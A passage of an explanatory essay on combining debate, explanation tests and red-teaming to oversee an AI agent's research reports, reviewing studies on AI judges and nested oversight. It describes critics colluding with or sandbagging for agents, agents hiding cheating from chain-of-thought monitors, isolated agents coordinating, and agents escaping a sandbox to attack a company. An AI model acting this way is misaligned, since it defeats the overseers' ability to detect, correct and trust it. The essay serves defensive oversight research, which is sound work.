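| Share of accepted reports that are false | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

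The later checks wrongly flag about 83 more true reports. When they work well, they also catch 15 more false reports, or one for every five or six false alarms. When their errors overlap with the critic's, they catch about four more, or one for every 22 false alarms. In that case, the developer would probably do better to spend the money on a different kind of check.

Overlap does mean that fewer true reports are wrongly flagged. If all three checks flagged the same ones, the total would be 45 instead of 128.

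### Roles that cooperate

Two roles might also collude. For example, the critic might find a flaw and not mention it. The reward discourages this somewhat, because the critic loses when the judge accepts the answer. But when one model plays both roles, the two rewards always add up to 1. A model that maximized its total reward, or pursued some goal outside the game, would lose nothing by letting the judge accept a false report.

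Kenton and colleagues came close to this in one version of their test with an answerer told to give wrong answers. They used a weakened judge and also told the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. At first, the critic accepted plainly faulty maths. The answerer's accuracy recovered here too, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win, but the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge believed the critic.

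Keeping the roles apart may not be enough either. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they should not be able to reach. A combined protocol could run the same test on its critic and its agent.

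Planted reports can expose a critic that always withholds the flaws it finds, but they are much worse at exposing one that does so occasionally. Suppose the red team plants 20 false reports. An honest critic that catches 80% of them will miss 4 on average. An equally capable critic that deliberately ignored a tenth of the flaws it found would miss between 5 and 6, and one batch is too small to reveal that difference. The developer would need many batches, or a second critic from another model family to look for flaws that the first should have found.

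### What each role may see

When an AI agent submits code for review, it usually explains what it did and why. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers think this makes the review less independent, because even a skilled reviewer tends to accept the agent's stated intent. The judge could instead read the claim and the log and write down a provisional verdict before seeing the agent's explanation. This takes longer, but it also shows how often the explanation changes the judge's mind.

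The critic needs the code and the logs. It is harder to decide whether it should also see the agent's chain of thought. A sentence there like "I'll leave out the prompts that fail" would save the critic a lot of searching. But if the critic quotes it and wins, the agent loses reward because of something it wrote in its reasoning, so the chain of thought affects training even though the judge never reads it directly. A developer who wants to keep the chain of thought out of training, so that it can serve as a separate check, therefore has to hide it from the critic as well.

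The agent should not see the results of held-back checks. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis notes that agents use the existing codebase as a reference for their next task. If the company saves its audit results or the audit's source code there, the agent may read them. The analysis also warns that an agent's consistent blind spots can carry over into the tests it writes, so the overseers should not rely on those tests as an independent check.

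The red team that attacks the whole protocol should see all the rules, because keeping a weakness secret doesn't remove it. Only the person who plants false reports should have the list of them, apart from a sealed copy held by someone who can withdraw the reports if that person is away.

### The order of the steps

The evidence has to be final before the debate starts. If the agent can edit the log after it hears an objection, the debate is no longer about the same report. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes OpenAI's recommendation to store agents' transcripts in a form nobody can alter later, such as write-once storage.

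The developer can then run the checks one after another and drop a report as soon as one check flags it. In the batch of 1,000, debate would flag 80 false reports and 45 true ones, so only 875 would need the second check. This saves money, but the developer never learns whether the later checks would have flagged the other 125. Putting a random tenth of all reports through every check would show how often the checks flag the same reports, at a modest extra cost.

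The order also affects how independent the checks are. A red team that has read the debate knows where to look, so it will probably find more. But it may concentrate on the critic's objections and miss the same flaws the critic missed. To reduce this problem, the red team could choose half of its attacks before it reads the debate and half afterwards.

A new version of the agent has to go through the sequence again. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers note that when a company replaces a model, the new one behaves differently at once, but the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until somebody updates them. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public. Repeating the full sequence for every small update would be very slow, so the developer might repeat only the planted reports for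 those and the full sequence for large updates.

### What each role earns

Because debaters earn their reward by winning, they have no direct reason to explain faithfully. The developer could add a penalty for unfaithful explanations. If a false account of the agent's reasons raises its chance of winning by Δ, and a test catches the false account with probability *p*, then the penalty *F*, measured in units of one win, has to satisfy

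*pF* > Δ.

For an advantage of 10 percentage points and a test that catches a quarter of false accounts, the penalty *F* has to exceed 0.4. But the penalty makes the test part of the reward, so the agent will learn to write accounts that pass it. A lower *p* requires a larger penalty, which increases what the agent gains from finding accounts that the test gets wrong.

It seems better to separate the two jobs. The debaters argue only about whether the answer is right, and the judge treats what they say as advocacy. A tester whose reward doesn't depend on the debate reruns the agent under changed conditions to find out why it gave the answer. This requires more runs, and the agent can still mislead the judge about its reasons during the debate, but nobody relies on the debate for those reasons.

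Requiring explanations to follow a set format can also lower accuracy. Kenton and colleagues had the answerer set out its solution in short numbered steps, with no critic. Accuracy reached a lower peak than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. The researchers speculate that meeting the format took effort away from the maths. When they showed the judge two solutions to compare, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Allowing draws in a debate did no better than having no critic. Developers should therefore test even sensible-sounding changes before adopting them.

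Word limits on critiques protect the judge but exclude some good objections, so the specification could exempt evidence that the judge can check directly. The critic would then have 100 words for its argument and could attach two lines of the log or a command that reproduces the error.

The developer should reward the red team only for finding new kinds of failure. Otherwise the red team may settle on one easy attack, as the investigator models did without a penalty for repetition. The red team also needs a model that is good at fooling the judge. That model should not share weights with the agent, because training it would then teach the agent the tricks that the protocol is supposed to stop.

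### Which results train the model

A developer who finds that the agent leaves out prompts will want to train it to stop. Suppose the agent leaves out prompts in 100 of 1,000 reports, and its chain of thought mentions the omission in 90 of those. A monitor reads the chain of thought, and the developer subtracts reward whenever the monitor finds such a mention. The agent can avoid the penalty by including every prompt, but then its results look worse and it gets less reward. It can also avoid the penalty, without losing any reward, by no longer mentioning the omission. After training, the monitor might find 5 cases instead of 90, although the agent still leaves out prompts in 95 reports.

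OpenAI's experiments in 2025 showed that putting a chain-of-thought monitor into the reward can produce obfuscated reward hacking, where the model keeps cheating but its reasoning no longer shows it, as summarised in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026). The reasoning in these experiments could be very frank. In one example, quoted in a reader's comment on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, the model wrote that the tests call only one function and that writing another one properly would be hard. Later in 2025, other researchers compared training incentives while holding accuracy constant, and also found that training against the monitor made models harder to monitor.

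The effect can also occur outside chains of thought, but it isn't inevitable. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* also describes experiments that trained models against monitors of their activations. Some settings produced honest models and others produced obfuscation, depending on how good the detector was, how heavily the developer penalised what it detected, and how strongly training kept the model close to its original behaviour. Without a separate way to measure the behaviour, a developer can't tell which outcome a falling score represents.

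Leaving the monitor out of the reward does not fully protect it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), models trained only to do well at the task became much harder to monitor in two settings, one using maths problems and the other using Lean. Training against the monitor made this worse. Adding a third reward helped:

*R* = *R*(task) + *R*(monitor) + *R*(information).

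The third part rewards reasoning that carries information about the output. The reasoning stayed monitorable when this part was included. In one setting the model unlearned its cheating during training, in the maths setting cheating never appeared, and with Lean it was much rarer but still occurred. A well-chosen reward may therefore make training against a monitor safer, though three settings are limited evidence.

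### Why OpenAI hides the chain of thought from its graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports that one guideline is that automated graders, the models whose scores determine the reward, should not see the chain of thought, so that the models being trained don't learn to evade monitoring.

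A company can break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses cases where graders saw the chain of thought while OpenAI was training some recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still aims to avoid such grading and is working on its internal processes to prevent it. In a combined protocol, the safest approach is probably for software to remove the chain of thought before a transcript reaches a grader or critic, and to record what each one received.

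Even if the rule works perfectly, the chain of thought may become less useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI were less optimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). They measured how well models can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how far models can control what their reasoning says. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase the second. Both measures are imperfect, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A held-back check on the chain of thought therefore needs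 an expiry date, after which someone has to show that it still works.

### The case for training on the checks

Some researchers object that oversight is less useful if a developer cannot train on its results. An audit may reveal that the agent leaves out prompts in 10% of its reports, which helps the company understand the agent but does not improve the agent's behavior.

Hubinger's worry about late inspections supports the same conclusion, since a deceptive model may already have learned to hide by then. But a detector is harder to deceive if the model has never trained against it. Which argument matters more depends on how good the detector is. If it misses almost nothing, the model has little to exploit, but if it misses a tenth of cases, training against it shows the model which deceptions work. Existing detectors seem closer to the second case.

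One intermediate option is for the developer to use a finding to fix the cause of a problem and leave the reward alone. If the agent omits prompts because its training tasks score only the final percentage, the developer can change the tasks so that a missing prompt counts as a failure. OpenAI's guidelines similarly include cleaning up training data and adjusting graders to penalise exploits.

The developer can also train against one detector and hold back another that was built from different examples. Suppose both initially flag 10% of reports, and training brings the first down to 1%. If the second falls to 2%, the behaviour has probably become rarer, but if it stays at 9%, the agent has probably learned to avoid the first detector. If the two detectors are too similar, the agent may learn to evade both at once. The held-back detector may also be unreliable if it was built from examples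 in which researchers told a model to cheat. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* cites a 2026 finding by Li and colleagues that monitors trained on such examples can miss cheating that arises through reinforcement learning.

Discarding versions that fail a held-back check also selects for versions that pass it, though much more weakly than a training run that uses a million scores. The specification should therefore limit the number of attempts and require a new check once the developer reaches that limit.

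### When the parts disagree

With three checks, the obvious rule is to go with the majority. In the illustrative batch, that would be a mistake. Assume that the two later checks also catch half of the false reports that debate caught, and that the three checks are independent. A rule that rejects a report only when at least two checks flag it would catch

100 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 65

false reports and miss 35. Debate alone misses only 20. The majority rule flags only six or seven true reports, so it might suit a company that can easily tolerate false reports but has very few people to review flags. For safety research, it seems better to let any single flag hold up a report until somebody has looked at it.

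Voting also treats the checks as if they answered the same question, which they often do not:

| The disagreement | What it probably means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wins the debate, but rerunning the test gives 40 harmful replies instead of 10 | The critic missed an error | Reject the report and use it to test future critics |
| The agent wins the debate, but a probe suggests that it is lying | The count may be right while the agent hides something else | Hold the report and investigate the agent |
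| The agent loses the debate, but the other checks find nothing | The critic may have persuaded the judge with a false objection | Have a person check the point that decided the debate |
| The agent wins the debate, but the red team gets a Welsh prompt past the filter | Both results may be right | Accept the count, but only for prompts like those in the test |

In general, reproducible evidence should take precedence over opinion, but only on the claim the evidence is about. The probe result is the most difficult case, because nobody can check it by reading the log. Rejecting reports on the probe result alone would punish honest agents for false alarms, but the judge cannot assess the result and so should not have the final say either. Holding the report while a person investigates avoids both problems, though it takes time.

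### When to escalate, reject or stop

Escalating a report means passing it to a person or a more thorough check. Rejecting it means nobody uses it, and stopping means the agent does no more work for now. Each action needs its own threshold, because stopping the agent holds up much more work than rejecting one report.

In the batch where the later checks work well, the three checks flag 95 false reports and about 128 true ones. At two hours each, reviewing them would take one person about 11 weeks of full-time work. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would wrongly clear nine or ten of the false reports, more than the five that get past all three checks, bringing the total that get through to about 15. Having a second person review every cleared report would help if the two reviewers work separately.

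If AI judges send people only the cases they are unsure about, as in DeepMind's plan, people will never see the mistakes the judges make confidently. It therefore makes sense to also send people a random sample of all cases.

Stopping requires a rule that people can apply quickly. OpenAI introduced one after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), teams are expected to pause the activity when an alert suggests that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

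Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the attack through its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, the monitoring flagged within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI knew what had happened in the attack when it improved the system.

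A false research report is rarely that urgent, so a developer can base its stop rule on planted reports. Suppose the red team adds 20 false reports to each batch of 1,000. If the protocol works as intended and lets 5% of false reports through, 4 or more of the 20 will get through in only about 1.6% of batches. If it lets 16% through because the checks overlap, that happens in about 41% of batches. A rule to stop when 4 or more planted reports get through would seldom interrupt a protocol that works, and would usually stop the faulty one within two or three batches.

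The specification also needs a rule for restarting, or the decision will depend on how much pressure there is to resume. When OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026, it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards before going ahead.

Someone needs the authority to do all this. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that published safety frameworks do not name a person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. They found a named role that can approve temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw that approval. The companies may have assigned these jobs internally. The researchers also warn that companies tend to remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything. Such a rule may be useless, or the event it is meant to detect may be rare, and testing it with a planted case is a better way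 to find out than deleting it.

### A specification for the filter reports

The following specification is an example. It assumes that the agent works in a sealed data centre and that a wrong report wastes money but does not directly endanger anyone. The developer would have to replace the thresholds with figures from its own tests.

| Item | Choice | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claims under review | The overseers write three claims: the log covers every prompt; harmful replies fell from 80 to 10 in 1,000; the filter blocks at most 2% of harmless replies. Why the agent reported these figures is a separate question. | An important fact may fall outside the three claims |
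| Models | The agent and the critic share weights and train together. The explanation tester and the red team use models from other families, chosen because they catch errors that the critic misses. The judge is the previous generation of the agent, with people for escalated cases. | The agent and critic may share blind spots or cooperate |
| Access | The critic sees the code and logs but not the chain of thought. The judge sees the claims and the log before the agent's explanation. The red team sees all the rules. The agent sees no results from held-back checks. | The critic has to find some flaws that the chain of thought would have revealed |
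| Order | Lock the log; judge's provisional verdict; debate; explanation test; red-team attacks, half of them chosen before the team reads the debate. A random tenth of reports go through every check, even after a flag. | Slow, and some checks examine reports that have already failed |
| Rewards | The agent and critic divide the judge's votes. Critiques have a limit of 100 words, excluding evidence that the judge can check. The tester earns its reward for accurate predictions, and the red team for new kinds of confirmed failure. | The debaters have no incentive to explain the agent's real reasons |
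| Training signals | Only debate verdicts train the agent. The filter's developers may train the filter on half of the failing prompts. | The agent may learn to exploit the judge |
| Held-back checks | The explanation tests, probe scores, chain-of-thought monitor, planted reports and the other half of the failing prompts. After five failed versions of the agent, the developer replaces these checks. | The agent may keep a fault that the developer knows about |
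| Disagreement | Any flag holds the report. A reproduced result decides the claim that it concerns. A probe score alone can start an investigation but cannot reject a report. | About 220 reviews for every 1,000 reports |
| Escalate | Two people separately review every flagged report, along with 2% of the unflagged ones. | Staff time |
| Reject | Any of the three claims is false, or the reviewers still disagree after a rerun. | Some true reports go unused |
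| Stop | At least 4 of 20 planted reports get through, or an alert about a breach of the data centre remains unexplained after 30 minutes. Work resumes after the cause is known and a new batch of planted reports passes. | An occasional stop with nothing wrong |
| Responsibility | One named person can stop the agent, and another has to approve a restart. Neither manages the project that needs the filter. | Delay when one of them is unavailable |

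## Testing whether the combination beats its parts

Following the full specification for the filter reports takes much more work than debate alone, so the developer needs to know whether the other parts improve the verdicts enough to justify the extra work. To find out, it has to compare the verdicts with the correct answers, which requires questions that the experimenters can answer but the judge cannot.

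### Where the right answers come from

One way to get such questions is sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, people with no legal training could use a model to answer questions about contract law, and lawyers could score the results. The protocol succeeds if the non-lawyers do as well with the model's help as the lawyers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, trace the idea to a 2021 proposal by Cotra, which Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022. Both teams replaced the experts with a fixed answer key, and Kenton and colleagues also replaced the non-experts with weaker models, which is faster and cheaper.

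Sandwiching stops working once the model is better than the lawyers, because nobody is left to score it. It also misses any mistake that the lawyers and the model share.

Another approach is to hide a text from the judge. The debaters read a long article and argue about a question on it, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. A tool confirms that the quotations are genuine. This gives the debaters a large advantage even if the judge is equally capable, and the experimenters can remove it at any time by showing the judge the article. But the advantage is only in information. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well, and a judge who understands quoted passages may still be unable to follow a proof.

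Researchers can also use maths, logic or programming problems and withhold the answers from the judge, so that the gap can come from real differences in ability. The judge may already know some of the answers, so the experimenters have to measure how well it does without help. The bigger limitation is that these problems have answer keys. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which people struggle to give feedback on if they do not understand the science. A protocol that works on school maths may not work on such a report. Short problems also leave little room for a thousand-step argument with one hidden error, so a protocol could do well on them without being tested on obfuscated arguments.

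The planted false reports are a test of this last kind, run on the work the judge will actually see. However, planted errors may be easier to find than the agent's own.

### Debate against consultancy

Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI, the consultant, argues for an answer without an opponent. The judge can usually question the consultant. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a bad case of RLHF in which the person giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

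In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about long articles for one or two turns, and the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when skilled human debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced those debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used the same hidden-text setting and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further.

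Later that year Kenton and colleagues tested whether this held beyond hidden texts, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks an article was hidden from the judge, five were ordinary questions on subjects such as maths and logic, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

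Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, though giving the judge the article worked better. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none over the judge answering alone, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters.

The measured benefit of debate therefore depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose a judge gets 70% of questions right alone, 60% after a consultancy and 72% after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by 12 points, but mostly because the consultant talked the judge out of right answers. A developer deciding whether to use debate should care about the two-point gain over the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

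In another version of the experiment, closer to real use, the AI chose which answer to argue for. The judge in a consultancy was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. Compared with consultancy, the judge in a debate did slightly worse when the debater had chosen the right answer and much better when it had chosen the wrong one.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. A judge who believed such aircraft had never existed would tend to choose the false statement. Two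 copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three turns of at most 100 words.

The 507 human judges were English speakers recruited online. Each judged a single case and chose a statement before and after the session. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one. This design measures both how often a debate corrects people and how often it misleads them.

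Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges who read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but this difference could be due to chance.

These results are stronger evidence that debate corrected people's starting beliefs than that it beats consultancy. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. The debate group's final accuracy was about 9 points higher, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −6 to +24 points. The groups' changes in accuracy differed by more, about 19 points, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

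Combining several people's verdicts helped. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the case after the debate brought no further improvement. More confident judges were also more accurate. Accuracy was 61.3% among all judges who read a debate on the statement they had to judge, including those who went on to a discussion, and 74% among the judges in that group who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

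The AI judges saw the same debates, and the results varied by model:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

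All the models except Gemma were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate, so replacing them with people would have lowered accuracy on these questions. Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left debate little to add. A judge that starts at 93% accuracy can gain at most seven percentage points.

To create AI judges that started out wrong, the researchers wrote either a correct or an incorrect general belief into each judge's instructions. Debate helped some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% across both groups of judges. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve overall, and debate mostly reinforced the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the incorrect one. These results may not show how a model treats its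 own mistakes, because the instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that kept its wrong belief may only have been following the first instruction.

### Using AI judges in place of people

Most of the verdicts in debate training will have to come from AI judges. These results suggest that a developer cannot assume that a protocol tested on people will work with an AI judge, or the reverse. The developer also cannot assume that two AI judges with similar starting scores will respond alike. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started within half a point of each other but were more than 11 points apart after the debates.

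The judge's prior knowledge seems to matter as much as whether the judge is a person. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when the judge has to abandon a belief. This would explain why debate helped Khan and colleagues' AI judges, which had not seen the text. It also makes debate fairly promising for the filter reports, because no judge knows in advance what is in the agent's log. The AI judge is more likely to fail when it already holds a wrong belief, such as that automatic graders are reliable. The developer should therefore test the judge on both kinds of question and report the scores separately.

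Adding more AI judges does not reliably improve accuracy. Going from three to seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain under any rule, and requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to give way to the majority. When the rules required agreement, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Without that requirement, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time.

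Panels that mixed different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven mixed judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate. The mixed judges also had different assigned personalities, so it's unclear which difference helped. Until someone tests these differences separately, a developer who wants a panel should probably use different models, collect their votes independently and skip the discussion.

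### Whether honesty pays

Judge accuracy is the natural measure for a check on finished work. For a training signal, the developer needs to know whether the model earns more by giving true answers than by giving false ones. The 2025 benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measures this advantage directly. If *s* is the score that a model receives for the answer it argues for, the advantage is

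*A* = mean *s* when the answer is true − mean *s* when the answer is false.

As the debate training by Wells and colleagues showed, verdicts can become less accurate and still reward true answers. The same can happen when a developer changes the protocol. Suppose that 90% of an agent's reports are true. Under consultancy, the judge approves 80% of reports, whether they are true or false. Its accuracy is

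(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 74%.

With a critic, the judge becomes more suspicious and approves 75% of the true reports and 40% of the false ones. Its accuracy is now

(0.9 × 0.75) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 73.5%.

Adding the critic very slightly reduced accuracy. But if each approval is worth one point, *A* rose from 0 to 0.35. The choosing experiment by Kenton and colleagues had the same pattern, with a small loss on right answers and a large gain on wrong ones.

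A positive *A* does not guarantee that training will produce honest answers. *A* is an average, so it could be positive even if lying is rewarded more than honesty on some questions, and the model would learn to lie on those. The model may also learn to lie more convincingly as it trains. It therefore makes sense to measure *A* again during training, and separately for each kind of question.

### Success as the capability gap grows

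Even a protocol that passes both tests has passed them only for one judge and one supervised model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap between them widens. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to escape supervision. Each model gets two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is *E*(G) and the Houdini's is *E*(H), the Guard wins with probability

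*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(H) − *E*(G)) / 400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in 11.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. They expect ratings to stay flat while models are too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line as ability increases, and level off once models play as well as possible. The important question is whether the Guard's line rises faster than the Houdini's.

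In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, the judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. On another set of questions, both were mostly flat. In a game where one player, the Houdini, hides a backdoor in a program and another, the Guard, tries to find it, the Houdini gained more from general ability than the Guard did. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they did not hide it any better.

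Engels and colleagues used these curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability is the product

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first supervisor in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point in either role, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. If the first supervisor oversees the final model directly, the Guard is 400 points behind and supervision succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, the Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at each step, so both steps succeed 25% of the time. Four steps give 33%, the highest chance for any number of steps. With eight steps, each step is more likely to succeed, but the chance that all eight do falls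 to 27%.

For their own games, Engels and colleagues estimate the probability that nested oversight succeeds at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players try to identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The figures fall further for stronger systems. Debate scores much higher than the other games, but its rules may explain some of the lead. The debates follow the design of Kenton and colleagues, in which a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, while guessing in the backdoor game would probably succeed less often. Engels and colleagues compare these results with the standards for other risky technologies, such as the American limit of one fatal failure per 100,000 hours for aircraft, and even 51.7% falls far short of that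 standard.

Researchers should test a combined protocol at several capability gaps between the model and the judge, because the benefit of combining methods may depend on the gap. If the full protocol scores 82% and debate alone scores 80% with a model slightly stronger than the judge, the extra parts hardly seem worth including. But they would seem worthwhile if the scores with a much stronger model were 75% and 60%.

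### An experiment with eight arms

To find out what each method contributes, the developer has to try every combination of debate, explanation and red-teaming, including none. That makes eight groups, or arms. The accuracies here are invented:

| Arm | Debate | Explanation | Red-teaming | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | – | – | 70% |
| 3 | – | Yes | – | 64% |
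| 4 | – | – | Yes | 66% |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | – | 73% |
| 6 | Yes | – | Yes | 75% |
| 7 | – | Yes | Yes | 69% |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |

In every arm, the judge sees the report and the log. When debate is on, a critic attacks the report and the agent replies. When explanation is on, the judge also sees the agent's account of why it reported the figure, and how well that account predicted the agent's behaviour in reruns. When red-teaming is on, the judge also sees the cases where the red team made the filter or the agent fail.

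The full protocol scores 80%, five points more than the best pair of methods, which is the comparison that matters to a buyer. If it had scored 75%, the developer could have dropped the explanations without lowering the score. The methods do not reinforce one another here, because their separate gains of 10, 4 and 6 points, added to the 60% that the judge scores alone, make exactly 80%. An experiment that compared only arms 1 and 8 would not have shown either result.

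The judge must have equal time in each arm. Otherwise arm 8 might win only because the judge spent an hour on each report instead of ten minutes. Computing power must be equal too, and arms with fewer methods should use the remainder for something simple, such as collecting more independent answers and taking the majority. This matters because, in a 2023 result by Huang and colleagues that Kenton and colleagues cite, debate between models did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

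Each arm also needs its own adversary, a model trained to get false reports approved under that arm's rules, with the same training budget as the other adversaries. If the developer trained one adversary against debate alone and used it in every arm, the full protocol would have an unfair advantage because the adversary would not have been trained against its other parts. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their results describe average cases and not the worst claims an adversary could find.

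### How many judgments it takes

Suppose the developer wants to distinguish the full protocol at 80% from the best pair at 75%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 judgments.

Eight arms need about 8,700 judgments in total, or 2,900 hours of work if each judgment takes 20 minutes. Testing whether the three methods together improve results by five points more than the sum of their separate effects would require about four times as many judgments per arm.

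These numbers assume independent judgments. If ten people judge each report and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 2,070 per arm. With an AI judge, more verdicts cost very little, but asking the same model about the same report a thousand times mostly produces the same verdict, so the developer needs about a thousand different reports.

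Most existing studies are much smaller than this. Carro and colleagues planned theirs to detect what statisticians call a medium effect, for which 200 people were enough. An experiment with 92 judges in each arm could reliably detect an increase from 75% to about 90%, but not a smaller one. Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks have 1,152 questions in total, which is enough to detect a five-point difference across all the tasks combined, but not within any one of them.

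None of the judge-accuracy studies from Michael and colleagues to Carro and colleagues crosses the three methods in this way. Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols, and Carro and colleagues compared five conditions with people, but these protocols and conditions differed in who argued, who chose the answer, what the judge could read and how many judges there were. The studies measure how debate affects a judge's accuracy, but not what explanation or red-teaming adds to debate.

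A developer who cannot run all eight arms could start with debate alone, the best pair and the full protocol. A pilot could identify the best pair, as long as the main experiment uses new reports, since the pair that did best in the pilot may have done so by luck.

### What a pass would license

If the full protocol scores 80% and beats every pair, the developer could reasonably prefer it for similar reports, provided the judge is the same and the agents are no further ahead of the judge than those tested. The developer would still have to handle one wrong verdict in five. Training on the verdicts would need a separate trial, because in the debate training experiments a judge's accuracy could change as the model learned. Passing the test would also provide only part of the evidence needed for the debate safety case.

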